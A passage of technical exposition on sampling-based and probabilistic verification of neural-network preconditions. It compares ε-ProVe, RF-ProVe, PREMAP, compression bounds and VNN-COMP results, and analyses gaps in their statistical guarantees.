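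The boxes share a large safe area that counts only once in the union, while the violations in their three separate corners all count. In general, the union's violation rate is at most ε times the sum of the boxes' volumes divided by the volume of the union. If the boxes don't overlap, this bound is ε. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues define a precondition's violation rate over the whole union, but their method RF-ProVe tests each box separately and allows overlaps, so the individual tests don't guarantee that the overall rate is at most ε.

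We can instead test the union directly. To draw a uniform point from it, we pick a box with probability proportional to its volume, draw a uniform point from that box and keep the point with probability 1/m, where m is the number of boxes that contain it. If we fix the boxes before sampling and all 299 points we keep pass, the union's violation rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, and we need no correction for the number of boxes.

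A test of the union gives a weaker guarantee for each box. If a box makes up 2% of the union, half of it can violate the property without pushing the overall rate above 1%. Someone who plans to use the boxes individually therefore needs to test each one separately.

### When the samples shape the box

All these calculations assume that we choose the box before drawing the samples that test it. If we use the samples to choose the region, passing may mean nothing. For example, we could take the unit square and cut out a tiny disc around every sampled violation. The remaining region passes on all the samples, however many we drew, but about 12.5% of it still violates the property.

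Boxes are less flexible than this region, so they can't avoid the samples as easily, but the zero-failure bound still does not apply to a box checked with the same samples that shaped it. RF-ProVe accepts a box without new samples if enough of the points that shaped it lie inside and all of those pass. The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples from the finished box.

The alternative is a bound that holds for every possible box at once. Blohm uses ε-nets, which are sets of points that contain at least one point from every region in a chosen class whose probability is at least ε. The regions here are the violating parts of all possible boxes. If our samples from the whole domain form an ε-net for these regions, then the violations in any box without a sampled violation have a probability of less than ε over the whole domain.

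The number of samples this takes depends on the flexibility of the class, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the class can pick out every subset. Boxes with two inputs can pick out every subset of four points arranged in a diamond. They can't do this for any five points, because some four of them include the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest, and any box that contains those four also contains the fifth. By the same reasoning, boxes with d inputs have a VC dimension of 2d. Considering only the violating part of each box doesn't increase the VC dimension.

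Blohm gives the following condition for s samples and a VC dimension of v, apart from a term that is negligible here:

s ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) · (ln(1/δ) + v ln(2s)).

For two inputs, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, this gives about 12,600 samples. An older formula, (8v/ε)·log2(13/ε), gives about 33,000. Unlike the zero-failure bound, both sample counts grow with the number of inputs. Blohm's condition requires about 32,900 samples for five inputs and 7.5 million for 784.

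The resulting limit is also relative to the whole domain. In the unit square, ε = 1% allows violations to cover an area of up to 0.01. That is at most 1.8% of the box up to 0.75, but it could be half of a box with an area of 0.02.

An ε-net can only rule out high violation rates. Estimating the rate for every box requires an ε-approximation. This takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors (*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020).

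### Compression bounds

General VC bounds are often loose, as Paccagnan and colleagues point out. For boxes, we can get a better bound by counting how many samples are needed to describe the result. Suppose we shrink a two-input box until each side touches a sample inside it. At most four samples then determine the box, and the other n − 4 played no part in defining it, so they can test it. There are C(n, 4) ways to choose four samples, and the union bound covers all of them if

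C(n, 4) · (1 − ε)^(n−4) ≤ δ.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes about 3,200 samples, a quarter as many as Blohm's condition requires. The limit is again a fraction of the domain, but a small change makes it a fraction of the box. If we draw 10,000 points from the domain, and a box determined by four of them contains at least 3,652 of the points, all of which pass, then we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of that box violates the property.

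This is the idea behind compression bounds, which let us use the same data to design something and test it. Pick-to-Learn, a method by Paccagnan and colleagues, applies this idea to any design procedure. It starts with a rough design and finds the data point that violates the requirement most severely. It adds this point to a training set, creates a new design from that set, and repeats until all the remaining data satisfy the requirement.

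To apply Pick-to-Learn to our example, we could start with the unit square as the box and add the sampled violation with the lowest output to the training set. We would then choose a new box that excludes every violation in the training set, and repeat until no sampled violation remains inside. If the training set ends up with k of the N samples, the limit ε is the solution of

(δ/N) · Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)^−(N−m) = 1,

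where the sum runs over m from k to N − 1. To reach a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, we need about 1,400 samples if the training set contains five points and about 4,900 if it contains 30. We only learn which limit we get after the procedure finishes, and this limit is also relative to the whole domain.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a problem similar to finding a precondition. They used 2,000 simulated final states of an oscillator to draw a region that contains most of the possible final states. At 99% confidence, the upper bound on the share of new states that fall outside the region averaged 3.4%. They also tested a method that holds back test data and conformal prediction, which holds back data to adjust the size of the region. With equally strong bounds, the median area of the region was 0.362 for Pick-to-Learn, 0.406 for the test-set method and 0.410 for conformal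 prediction.

The two competing methods had a small advantage in this comparison because each could use the best result from nine ways of dividing the data. According to the paper, choosing among nine tests reduces the overall confidence for conformal prediction from 99% to 91%. Pick-to-Learn still produced smaller regions because it did not have to hold back data.

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses a compression bound for neural networks that certify the behaviour of a dynamical system. It contrasts this bound with an earlier approach whose guarantees scale exponentially with the dimension of the space the samples come from, although the two approaches guarantee different things.

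Saving samples this way matters most when data are hard to collect, for example when each point requires a flight test. If we can run the network on as many random inputs as we like, it is easier to find a box with one set of samples and test it with 299 new ones. The resulting limit then applies directly to the box.

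## How do sampling methods assemble a whole precondition?

The zero-failure test covers one box at a time, so a sampling method needs a way to choose which boxes to test. ε-ProVe, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, starts with the whole input domain and cuts it into smaller pieces until they pass the test. RF-ProVe, by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, labels random inputs and uses decision trees to find candidate boxes.

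### How ε-ProVe divides the domain

Like PreBoxes, ε-ProVe first makes the network return a single number that is negative when the property fails. It then keeps a list of undecided regions, initially just the input domain, and repeats four steps.

1. Take a region from the list and draw n random inputs from it.
2. Run the network on these inputs and record the smallest and largest outputs.
3. If the smallest output is zero or more, accept the region as safe. If the largest is negative, reject it as unsafe.
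4. Otherwise, cut the region in two and put both parts on the list.

A region at the minimum size is not cut again. If it is still undecided, ε-ProVe leaves it out of the precondition.

The smallest and largest sampled outputs give an estimate of the region's output range. This estimate always lies inside the true range, whereas a verifier's interval always contains it. Tolerance limits tell us how much of the region may give outputs outside the estimate. (*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses the same limits to tighten a verifier's linear bounds.)

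The ε in the method's name is the minimum side length of a region. We call it s, because ε already stands for the violation rate.

In the two-input network, an input is safe if x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. The samples from the unit square include violations, so we cut the square at x1 = 0.5. Only the left half passes, so we cut the right half at x2 = 0.5. Its lower part passes, which leaves the square where both inputs exceed 0.5. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs runs along this square's diagonal, so cutting it into quarters gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two smaller copies of the same problem.

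| Minimum side (s) | Accepted boxes | Undecided squares | Safe area missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 85.7% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 0.0625 | 92.9% |
| 1/8 | 5 | 4 | 0.0313 | 96.4% |
| 1/16 | 9 | 8 | 0.0156 | 98.2% |
| 1/512 | 257 | 256 | 0.0005 | 99.94% |

Halving s halves the missed area and, as with the staircase of boxes, roughly doubles the number of boxes. The missed volume also shrinks in proportion to s when there are more inputs.

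### Where ε-ProVe cuts

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tried five rules for choosing the cut. Four cut either the widest side or a random one, at either the median or the mean of the safe samples. The fifth searches for the cut that best separates safe samples from violations. They tested the rules on a network with two inputs, a robot controller with 22 inputs and an ACAS Xu network with five.

| Side to cut | Position of the cut | 2 inputs | 22 inputs | ACAS Xu |
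|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | Median | 731 boxes, 0.5 s | 1,196 boxes, 81 s | 3,540 boxes, 29 s |
| Widest | Mean | 678 boxes, 1.2 s | 739 boxes, 102 s | 1,613 boxes, 39 s |
| Random | Median | 2,319 boxes, 1.9 s | Over 5 minutes | 22,853 boxes, 260 s |
| Random | Mean | 1,757 boxes, 2.9 s | Over 5 minutes | 31,515 boxes, 300 s |
| Best separation | Best separation | 355 boxes, 0.4 s | 845 boxes, 75 s | 2,462 boxes, 27 s |

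They chose the fifth rule as the best compromise. It was the fastest on all three networks, but cutting the widest side at the mean gave fewer boxes on two of them and covered more of the safe inputs on the smallest network (99.9%, compared with 99.2%).

### What ε-ProVe's theorem guarantees

The theorem scales every input to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that each cut halves one side of a region. Suppose the method accepts at most m regions and rejects at most m. The number of samples per region must be

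n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − ε).

With confidence 1 − δ, the theorem then makes two claims for a network with d inputs.

- **Safety:** violations make up at most a fraction ε of each accepted box.
- **Coverage:** the accepted boxes have at least ((k − 2)/k)^d times the volume of the exact precondition. Here k is the largest whole number for which we can divide the exact precondition into boxes whose sides are all at least k·s long. The claim requires k to be at least 3 and ε to be less than s^d.

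The safety claim is the zero-failure bound applied to each box. The boxes do not overlap, so the bound also holds for their union. ε-ProVe draws new samples from every region, so data reuse is not a problem. A region's samples may determine where to cut it, but they are not used to test the two pieces.

However, the proof does not count every test. In our example with s = 1/512, the method accepts 257 regions and rejects 255, so the theorem allows m = 257. But the method also tests the 256 undecided squares and all the regions it cuts, for a total of 1,535 tests. With ε = 0.5% and 99.9% confidence, correcting for all 1,535 tests instead of 257 raises the number of samples needed per region from 2,486 to 2,842.

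The experiments allowed up to 18 cuts in a row. A tree of this depth has at most 524,287 regions. Covering them all would close the gap in the proof and would take 4,006 samples per region instead of 3,500, only about 14% more.

Choosing m is a related problem, because we only learn the number of regions after running the method. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues suggest using an upper limit based on s, or guessing m and doubling the guess until a run returns no more regions than guessed. Each extra run adds another chance of error, so the guessing approach also needs a correction.

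The coverage claim relies on a grid with spacing s. A safe box may start and end partway through a grid cell, so each side can lose up to one cell's width at each end. If a side is k cells long, at least k − 2 remain, which gives the factor (k − 2)/k for each input. The next step in the proof is the claim that the method eventually accepts every grid cell completely within a safe box, either on its own or as part of a larger region.

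The argument does not apply directly to our two-input network, because no finite number of boxes fills a shape with a slanted side. But we can apply it to boxes inside the precondition. For example, two boxes with sides of at least 0.5 form the L-shaped region, which has an area of 0.75. If s = 1/16, then k = 8, and the theorem guarantees coverage of (6/8)² of that area, which is 48% of the exact precondition. The actual coverage is 98.2%.

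The condition ε < s^d keeps the method from wrongly rejecting a region that contains a safe grid cell, but the number of samples it requires grows quickly with the number of inputs. To guarantee 90% coverage with two inputs, k must be at least 39, so s can be at most 1/39. One region then needs about 4,600 samples at 95% confidence. With five inputs, k must be at least 96, and one region needs about 24 billion samples.

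The experiments did not meet this condition. After 18 halvings, a region has 0.0004% of the domain's volume, far below the 0.5% used for ε. But the practical loss is small because, with high confidence, safe inputs make up at most 0.5% of each rejected region, and therefore at most 0.5% of the total rejected volume.

The experiments also did not split regions in half. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues say the theorem extends to any rule that leaves each part with at least a fixed share of the region, but they give no such minimum for their preferred rule. One box that rule produced measured about 0.0002 by 0.0004, whereas nine halvings per input would have left sides of about 0.002. Where the cuts fall affects the coverage claim but not the safety claim.

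### ε-ProVe's results

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tested three small networks, three controllers that steer a robot without a map, and 33 ACAS Xu networks, which they tested on one standard property. The property for the robot controllers was that they should not choose an unsafe action in a dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is in front of the robot. All tests used ε = 0.5% and 99.9% confidence. The table leaves out one robot controller and one ACAS Xu network that were safe on the whole domain.

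| Networks | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Boxes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small networks | 2 | 64 | 251–335 | 98.0–99.2% | 0.3–0.4 s |
| 2 robot controllers | 22 | 128 | 545 and 845 | 95.8% and 94.7% | 61 s and 76 s |
| 32 ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 300 | 601–2,875 | 97.3–99.8% | 4–28 s |

For the small networks, an exact method that repeatedly cuts the domain and calls a verifier on each piece took between 196 and 234 minutes per network. It found the 0.8% to 2% of safe inputs that ε-ProVe missed and allowed no violations. The difference in speed is partly due to the choice of exact method, since Sotoudeh and Thakur's takes only seconds on two-dimensional slices of ACAS Xu.

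The exact method was too slow on the larger networks, so their true safe share was estimated from a million random inputs, and the estimate took less than a second.

The high coverage on ACAS Xu is less impressive given that between 97% and 99.9% of the domain was safe in every case. On one network, 0.75% of the domain violated the property, but the boxes left out 2.53%, so a monitor using the boxes would reject more than three times as much of the domain as necessary.

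For the two networks that ε-ProVe found safe on the whole domain, the verifier VeriNet confirmed no violations. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also used an exact method to measure the violation rate in each of the 252 boxes for one small network. It was zero in 250 boxes, 0.031% in one and 0.049% in the other. They give the expected limit as 0.05%, but the setting they used allows 0.5%, so even the worst box had only about a tenth of the allowed rate.

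### How RF-ProVe reads boxes from decision trees

ε-ProVe cuts the domain into pieces that never overlap, so a cut that helps in one place can also split a large safe box elsewhere. RF-ProVe reduces this fragmentation by dividing the domain in many different ways and combining the best boxes from each.

It begins by drawing 20,000 random inputs and using the network to label each one safe or unsafe. It then trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a different random resample of the data. A decision tree applies a series of tests that each compare one input variable with a threshold, such as whether x1 is at most 0.5. Training sets the thresholds to separate the two labels as well as possible. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, and the test results along the path define a box.

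For the two-input network, one tree might first split on whether x1 is at most 0.5. The "yes" branch ends in a safe leaf, the left half of the square. The "no" branch might split on whether x2 is at most 0.5, which gives a second safe leaf. These two boxes cover 86% of the safe inputs. Another tree might use 0.75 as its threshold for both inputs, which gives the square where both are at most 0.75. Together, the three boxes cover 92.9%.

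A random forest normally classifies an input by combining its trees' votes, but RF-ProVe uses only the boxes. It goes through the trees one at a time.

1. Collect the leaves that contain only safe training points.
2. Accept a leaf's box immediately if it contains at least n of these points, where n is the sample size for the zero-failure test.
3. For any other leaf, draw n new points from its box, and accept the box only if they are all safe.
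4. Remove any box that lies completely inside another.
5. Estimate the coverage with new random inputs, and stop if it has reached the target.

In the main experiments, ε = 0.5% and δ = 0.1%, so n = 1,379. Each path in a tree has at most five splits, so a tree has up to 32 leaves. If the training points were spread evenly across 32 leaves, each leaf would have 625, fewer than n, so most leaves probably need new samples.

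Shallow trees produce large boxes that are easy to read because each box limits at most five inputs, but some properties depend on more inputs than that. Suppose an input is safe when its 30 values, each between 0 and 1, add up to at most 15. A box that limits only five of the values always contains violations, because the other 25 can all equal 1. RF-ProVe would need deeper trees to cover much of the safe region, which would leave fewer training points in each leaf.

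### RF-ProVe's guarantee on purity

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues call the safe fraction of a box its purity, and claim that violations make up at most a fraction ε of the returned region. The zero-failure bound proves this limit with confidence 1 − δ for a single box tested with new samples, but the argument extending it to the whole region has gaps.

The sample size does not account for the number of boxes. According to the paper, a tree with up to 1,024 candidate boxes would need fewer than 1.5 million samples in total. This matches 1,379 samples per box, which gives each box its own 0.1% chance of error. To keep the chance of any error across all 1,024 boxes at 0.1%, each box would need 2,761 samples. For the largest forest in the paper, which has 32,000 boxes, each box would need 3,448.

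The proof also adds the volumes of overlapping boxes as if they were disjoint, so it can miss a violation rate above ε in their union.

Accepting a leaf based on its training points causes a different problem, because those points were also used to place its sides. Suppose each side of a box stops at the first sampled violation it meets. With one such side, a box that contains 1,379 safe points has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding the 0.5% limit, as intended. With five such sides, each next to a separate unsafe area, the chance is about 18%, and the box must contain about 2,960 safe points to bring the chance back to 0.1%.

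This calculation does not account for the different boxes the tree could produce depending on which inputs it cuts. A bound that covers every possible box, such as the condition Blohm derives from the VC dimension, would require about 2.1 million training points for eight inputs and a box of this size. Drawing new samples for the full leaves would require far fewer points.

### RF-ProVe's guarantee on coverage

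The coverage theorem resembles ε-ProVe's. It assumes that the trees cut only along a grid with spacing s and keep cutting until every leaf contains a single label. It also assumes that the exact precondition consists of boxes whose sides are all at least k·s long, with k ≥ 3. Under these assumptions, it guarantees coverage of at least ((k − 2)/k)^d. However, a tree limited to five questions may have to stop cutting earlier, and an ordinary random forest can place its cuts anywhere, not just on the grid.

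The theorem requires at least n training points in every safe grid cell, so the total number of training points, m, must be greater than n/s^d. Since no side is longer than 1 and k must be at least 3, s can be at most 1/3. With n = 1,379, even this coarse grid requires more than 37,000 points for three inputs. The experiments used 20,000, and every benchmark has three or more inputs, so the theorem applies to none of them.

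For eight inputs, the coarsest possible grid takes about 9 million points and guarantees only 0.015% coverage. Finer grids give better guarantees but need far more points.

All the trees resample the same 20,000 training points, so if none of those points falls in a cell, no tree will have any there. The proof assumes instead that each tree has an independent set of training points, so that a later tree could have points in a cell that an earlier one missed.

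RF-ProVe estimates its coverage from 10,000 new inputs, so it does not need the theorem to report that figure. If half of the inputs are safe and 90% of those are covered, the true coverage is at least 89.3% with 95% confidence. The method repeats this estimate after each tree and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target, which makes the final figure slightly optimistic. One more estimate after stopping, with new inputs, would remove that bias.

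### RF-ProVe's results

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, PREMAP and, on the smallest benchmark, Matoba and Fleuret's exact method. The coverage targets were 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two benchmarks. RF-ProVe's figures are averaged over three runs, and those for VCAS are also averaged over its networks. "Pieces" are polytopes for the exact method and PREMAP, and boxes for RF-ProVe and ε-ProVe.

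| Network | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Violations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (3 inputs, 21 neurons) | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole (4 inputs, 128 neurons) | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
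| Lunarlander (8 inputs, 128 neurons) | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (8 inputs, 512 neurons) | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, the exact method found the 9.5% of safe inputs that RF-ProVe left out, but it was far slower than the others. PREMAP reached the target in 13 seconds, with a proof, so saving 12 seconds is little reason to accept violations on a network of this size.

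The evidence for sampling is stronger on Dubinsrejoin, where RF-ProVe was the only method to reach 90% coverage and took a tenth of PREMAP's time. ε-ProVe ran out of memory there after producing almost 5,000 boxes. RF-ProVe needed far fewer boxes than ε-ProVe on every benchmark, but it was slower on Cartpole and Lunarlander, so its main advantage on those two networks is a shorter description of the precondition.

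The measured violation rates never exceeded the 0.5% limit, so the gaps in the purity proof did no visible harm in these experiments. When Marzari, Bicego and colleagues skipped the test on new samples and accepted every leaf that looked safe in the training data, the violation rate on Lunarlander rose from 0.3% to 3.5% and the number of boxes from 42 to 190. On Dubinsrejoin, the violation rate rose from 0.3% to 3.4% and the number of boxes from 136 to 308. On Cartpole, the violation rate hardly changed, at 0.39% without the test and 0.3% with it.

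In a separate test on synthetic data with 2 to 30 inputs, coverage stayed above 75% and violations stayed below the 5% limit. That limit was ten times the one in the main experiments, and the test used only 200 new points per box. The number of boxes grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The results depend on the shape of the safe region. For the region where 30 numbers add up to at most 15, trees with five questions could not come close to 75% coverage, even with a 5% violation limit.

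### Other ways to propose boxes

The zero-failure test works with any method of proposing boxes, as long as the test samples are new. PreBoxes, by Liu and colleagues, already proposes boxes and verifies them in separate steps, so we could replace its verifier with random sampling. For the two-input network, a 10 × 10 grid gives six merged boxes with 97% coverage. If 477 new points in each box all passed, we would have 95% joint confidence that every box has a violation rate of at most 1%. This takes 2,862 runs of the network instead of six verifier calls. Sampling would also let PreBoxes handle networks that its verifier does not support, though not networks with many more inputs.

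A related method, presented by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, finds safe and unsafe regions and uses them to compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a random input is safe. For uniformly distributed inputs to our two-input network, the three boxes from the staircase have a total area of 0.8125, and the unsafe square where both inputs exceed 0.75 has an area of 0.0625. The probability of safety is therefore between 81.25% and 93.75%, and the true value is 87.5%. The safe regions could also serve as a precondition, although the method aims to narrow the range, which also requires finding unsafe regions.

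## Which approach reaches larger networks, and which covers more of the safe inputs?

Random sampling can test a given region on networks that are too large for current verifiers, but so far this advantage has not extended to finding preconditions. PREMAP2 found proven preconditions for a traffic sign classifier with 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer, whereas the largest network in the RF-ProVe experiments has 512 neurons. Neither approach covers more of the safe inputs in general, and their coverage figures measure slightly different things.

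### Checking, finding and describing regions

A method for building a precondition must find regions worth checking, check them, and describe the result. Sampling mainly reduces the computation needed for checking.

The zero-failure test needs 299 samples for ε = 1% and 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Each sample takes one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so 299 passes take about 4 million multiplications. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and uses many of them repeatedly in each pass, so the 299 passes take at least 41 billion multiplications, which is still little work for a graphics card.

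A verifier's computing requirements grow much faster. A linear bound has one coefficient for each input, and a 640 × 640 colour image has about 1.2 million inputs. Storing one such bound for each of a million neurons would take about 4,900 GB. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB for the object detectors it studies.

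Even if each test takes little compute, we still have to choose which regions to test, and a grid over all the inputs quickly gets too many cells as the number of inputs grows. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe avoid this by splitting the domain only along the inputs that seem to matter, which works when the property depends on few of them. Growing a box around a centre point takes about ten tests regardless of the number of inputs, but each box may cover a negligible part of the domain.

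Sampling does not shorten the description either. A single box takes 1,568 numbers for a digit image and about 2.5 million for a 640 × 640 colour image. Polytopes can take more. PREMAP described the safe images around one digit with 563 polytopes. If each polytope has nine inequalities, one for each competing digit, the description contains about 4 million numbers, compared with about 130,000 weights in the network.

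### Why coverage says little about images

Suppose the safe inputs form a box, and a method finds a box inside it whose sides are all 1% too short. The smaller box covers 98% of the safe inputs if the network has two input dimensions, but only 0.04% if it has 784.

| Inputs | Example | Coverage if every side is 1% short | Side length needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Our two-input network | 98.0% | 94.9% |
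| 5 | ACAS Xu | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| 22 | Robot controller | 80.2% | 99.5% |
| 108 | 6 × 6 colour patch | 33.8% | 99.9% |
| 784 | Digit image | 0.04% | 99.99% |
| 3,072 | 32 × 32 colour image | 4 × 10^−12 % | 99.997% |

High coverage can be just as misleading. Suppose all images that differ from a given digit by at most 0.09 in each pixel are safe. The images that differ by at most 0.0891 fill only 0.04% of this region. A precondition could exclude all of them, including the original digit, and still have 99.96% coverage. Uniform sampling also rarely tests this inner part, since only about one random image in 2,600 falls there.

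Polytopes can follow slanted boundaries, so they lose less coverage than boxes as the number of inputs grows. This helps explain how PREMAP reached 75% coverage around a digit image.

Almost all of the volume in the full range of pixel values consists of images that look like static, so we can learn almost nothing about real digits from coverage. For image classifiers, researchers often report certified accuracy instead, which is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label to every input within a stated radius. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a classifier of small photographs that labels 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at a radius of 2/255.

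### Why the coverage figures are not like for like

Coverage is usually estimated from random inputs, even when a verifier has proved the region safe. These estimates are least reliable when few inputs are safe. If 0.1% of the domain is safe, 10,000 random inputs will include about ten safe ones. If the precondition contains nine of those ten, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7%.

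A region that a statistical method accepts can contain violations, so dividing its whole area by the safe area overstates its coverage. In our two-input network, the box up to 0.8 has an area of 0.64 and the safe area is 0.875, which gives 73.1%, but the safe part of the box covers only 72.6%. The error is small when the violation rate is small. A rate of 0.5% inflates the coverage by a factor of about 1.005.

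The figures are not comparable even if violations are left out of the count, because the permitted violation rate also determines which regions a method can accept. On one ACAS Xu network that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tested, 0.75% of the domain violates the property. With ε = 1%, a test that allows a few failures could accept the whole domain as one box, which would give 100% coverage but include every violation. A sound method has to exclude the violations, and it usually loses some safe inputs near them.

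Coverage figures therefore need the violation rate beside them, as in the comparison of RF-ProVe with PREMAP.

### How far proofs reach

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, provides the broadest comparison of verifiers. Each question consists of a network, an input region, a condition on the output and a time limit. In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving that the condition holds in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

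Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. Three tools solved all 186 verification problems for ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and others never finished.

The next table gives the best result on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
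| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Aircraft component wear | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Digits and small colour images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

How hard a question is depends on more than the number of parameters. The image generators include the largest networks in the table, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. The CIFAR-100 networks are smaller, but more questions about them remained open, partly because the benchmark's proposers had removed the questions a basic verifier could answer.

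VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, with 150,528 inputs. The questions about it range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so some involve only a very small region. For some other kinds of network, the benchmarks use reduced versions. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and one object detector is a version of YOLOv2 that takes 52 × 52 images and has a much smaller core than the original.

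Even moderately sized classifiers can take a long time to verify. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the questions about one network.

The competition also included SobolBox, a tool that relies on samples. It spreads points evenly through the region, uses optimisers to search for extreme outputs, and declares the region safe if the estimated output range contains no violation. Its developer describes these safe verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox answered 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions without an error. It answered all 21 questions about the image generators but got two wrong. It cannot handle more than 21,201 varying inputs, which is the limit of its method for spreading points.

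Two other tools, NNV and n2v, offer both proofs and conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. Ladner and colleagues report the NNV team's explanation that conformal prediction scales better to large networks and inputs. None of these results involved finding a precondition, because each problem already specified the input region to check.

### Sampling on full-size object detectors

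Liu, Chi and colleagues applied sampling to much larger inputs. They studied YOLO, a family of networks that detect objects in an image and draw a labelled rectangle around each one. Their guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), has the same form as the zero-failure test's.

The experiments used medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 photographs with more than 520 objects. For each photograph, the region contained every image that differed from it by at most 1/255 or 2/255 in each colour value. The property required YOLO to still detect a given object with the correct label and a sufficiently accurate rectangle. A rectangle was accurate enough if the area it shared with the true rectangle was at least 0.5 or 0.7 of the total area the two covered.

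YOLO's network proposes many overlapping rectangles, and a separate step called non-maximum suppression discards the duplicates. The method covers both stages:

1. Run the network on 30,000 random images from the region and record how far each output moves from its value on the original photograph.
2. Draw 5,000 more images and adjust all the recorded ranges by one common factor so that they just contain every new output.
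3. Use an optimisation solver to check whether non-maximum suppression keeps a correct rectangle for every combination of outputs within these ranges.
4. If the check fails, take the output that caused the failure and use samples, including 2,000 new ones, to estimate how close the network's real outputs come to it. If they stay far enough away, remove the area around it and check again.

With one round of step 4, the 37,000 samples give ε = 2% and δ = 2%. The second step only has to find one number, so its sample size does not grow with the number of outputs. By contrast, Liu, Chi and colleagues calculate that DeepPAC, which fits linear formulas to the network's behaviour, would need more than 100 million samples and a linear program with more than 10^12 variables. The number of samples needed stays manageable for a fixed yes-or-no test, but may not when we use the samples to fit a detailed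 model.

The zero-failure test could support the same claim about a single object with far fewer samples. If the complete detector finds the object in 194 random images from the region, we have 98% confidence that it misses the object in at most 2% of them. But with the larger sample, we can also use the output ranges to check other properties, such as whether a false object appears.

The main results table lists run times from 42.8 to 147.2 without giving a unit. The method ran 4 to 10 times faster than a competing sampling method that used a million samples and gave a weaker guarantee. When Liu, Chi and colleagues checked their certificates with a million random perturbations, at least 98.6% of the certified detections were robust. The method certified between 85% and 97% of the robust detections.

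The guarantee covers random noise but not deliberate attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the certified limits on rectangle accuracy differed by an average of 0.39 to 0.53 from the worst values an attack found. Liu, Chi and colleagues also kept the radius small because a few samples were enough to find failures at larger radii.

As in VNN-COMP, the user supplies each region. A radius of 1/255 lets each input vary over at most 2/255 of its range, so with 1.2 million inputs the region covers less than 10^-2,500,000 of the domain. Certifying such regions around photographs can be useful, but no realistic number of them would cover a measurable part of the domain.

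### Linear bounds with sampled ranges

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* presents PT-LiRPA, which combines sampling with the linear bounds of CROWN. These bounds depend on the limits l and u for the input to each ReLU, which can be much too wide. In Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli's worked example with two inputs and two hidden layers, interval propagation gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the true range is −33 to about 18.9.

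PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs from the region and records the smallest and largest values that reach each ReLU. It uses these values as l and u, then computes the linear bounds as usual.

In the earlier example, linear bounds place ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −0.5 and 0.5 for x in [−1, 1]. If this difference feeds into another ReLU, linear bounds can only show that the new ReLU's output is at most 0.5. With PT-LiRPA, every sample gives a difference of 0, so the range is a single point and the upper bound is exactly 0.

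Sampled ranges can also be too narrow, which can make the bounds wrong. In our two-input network, the input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1 on the unit square. Suppose 100 random points give a range from −0.9 to 0.9. The upper line becomes 0.5z + 0.45, which is 0.95 at z = 1, although the ReLU returns 1 there. The resulting lower bound for f(1, 1) is −0.45, which is above the true value of −0.5.

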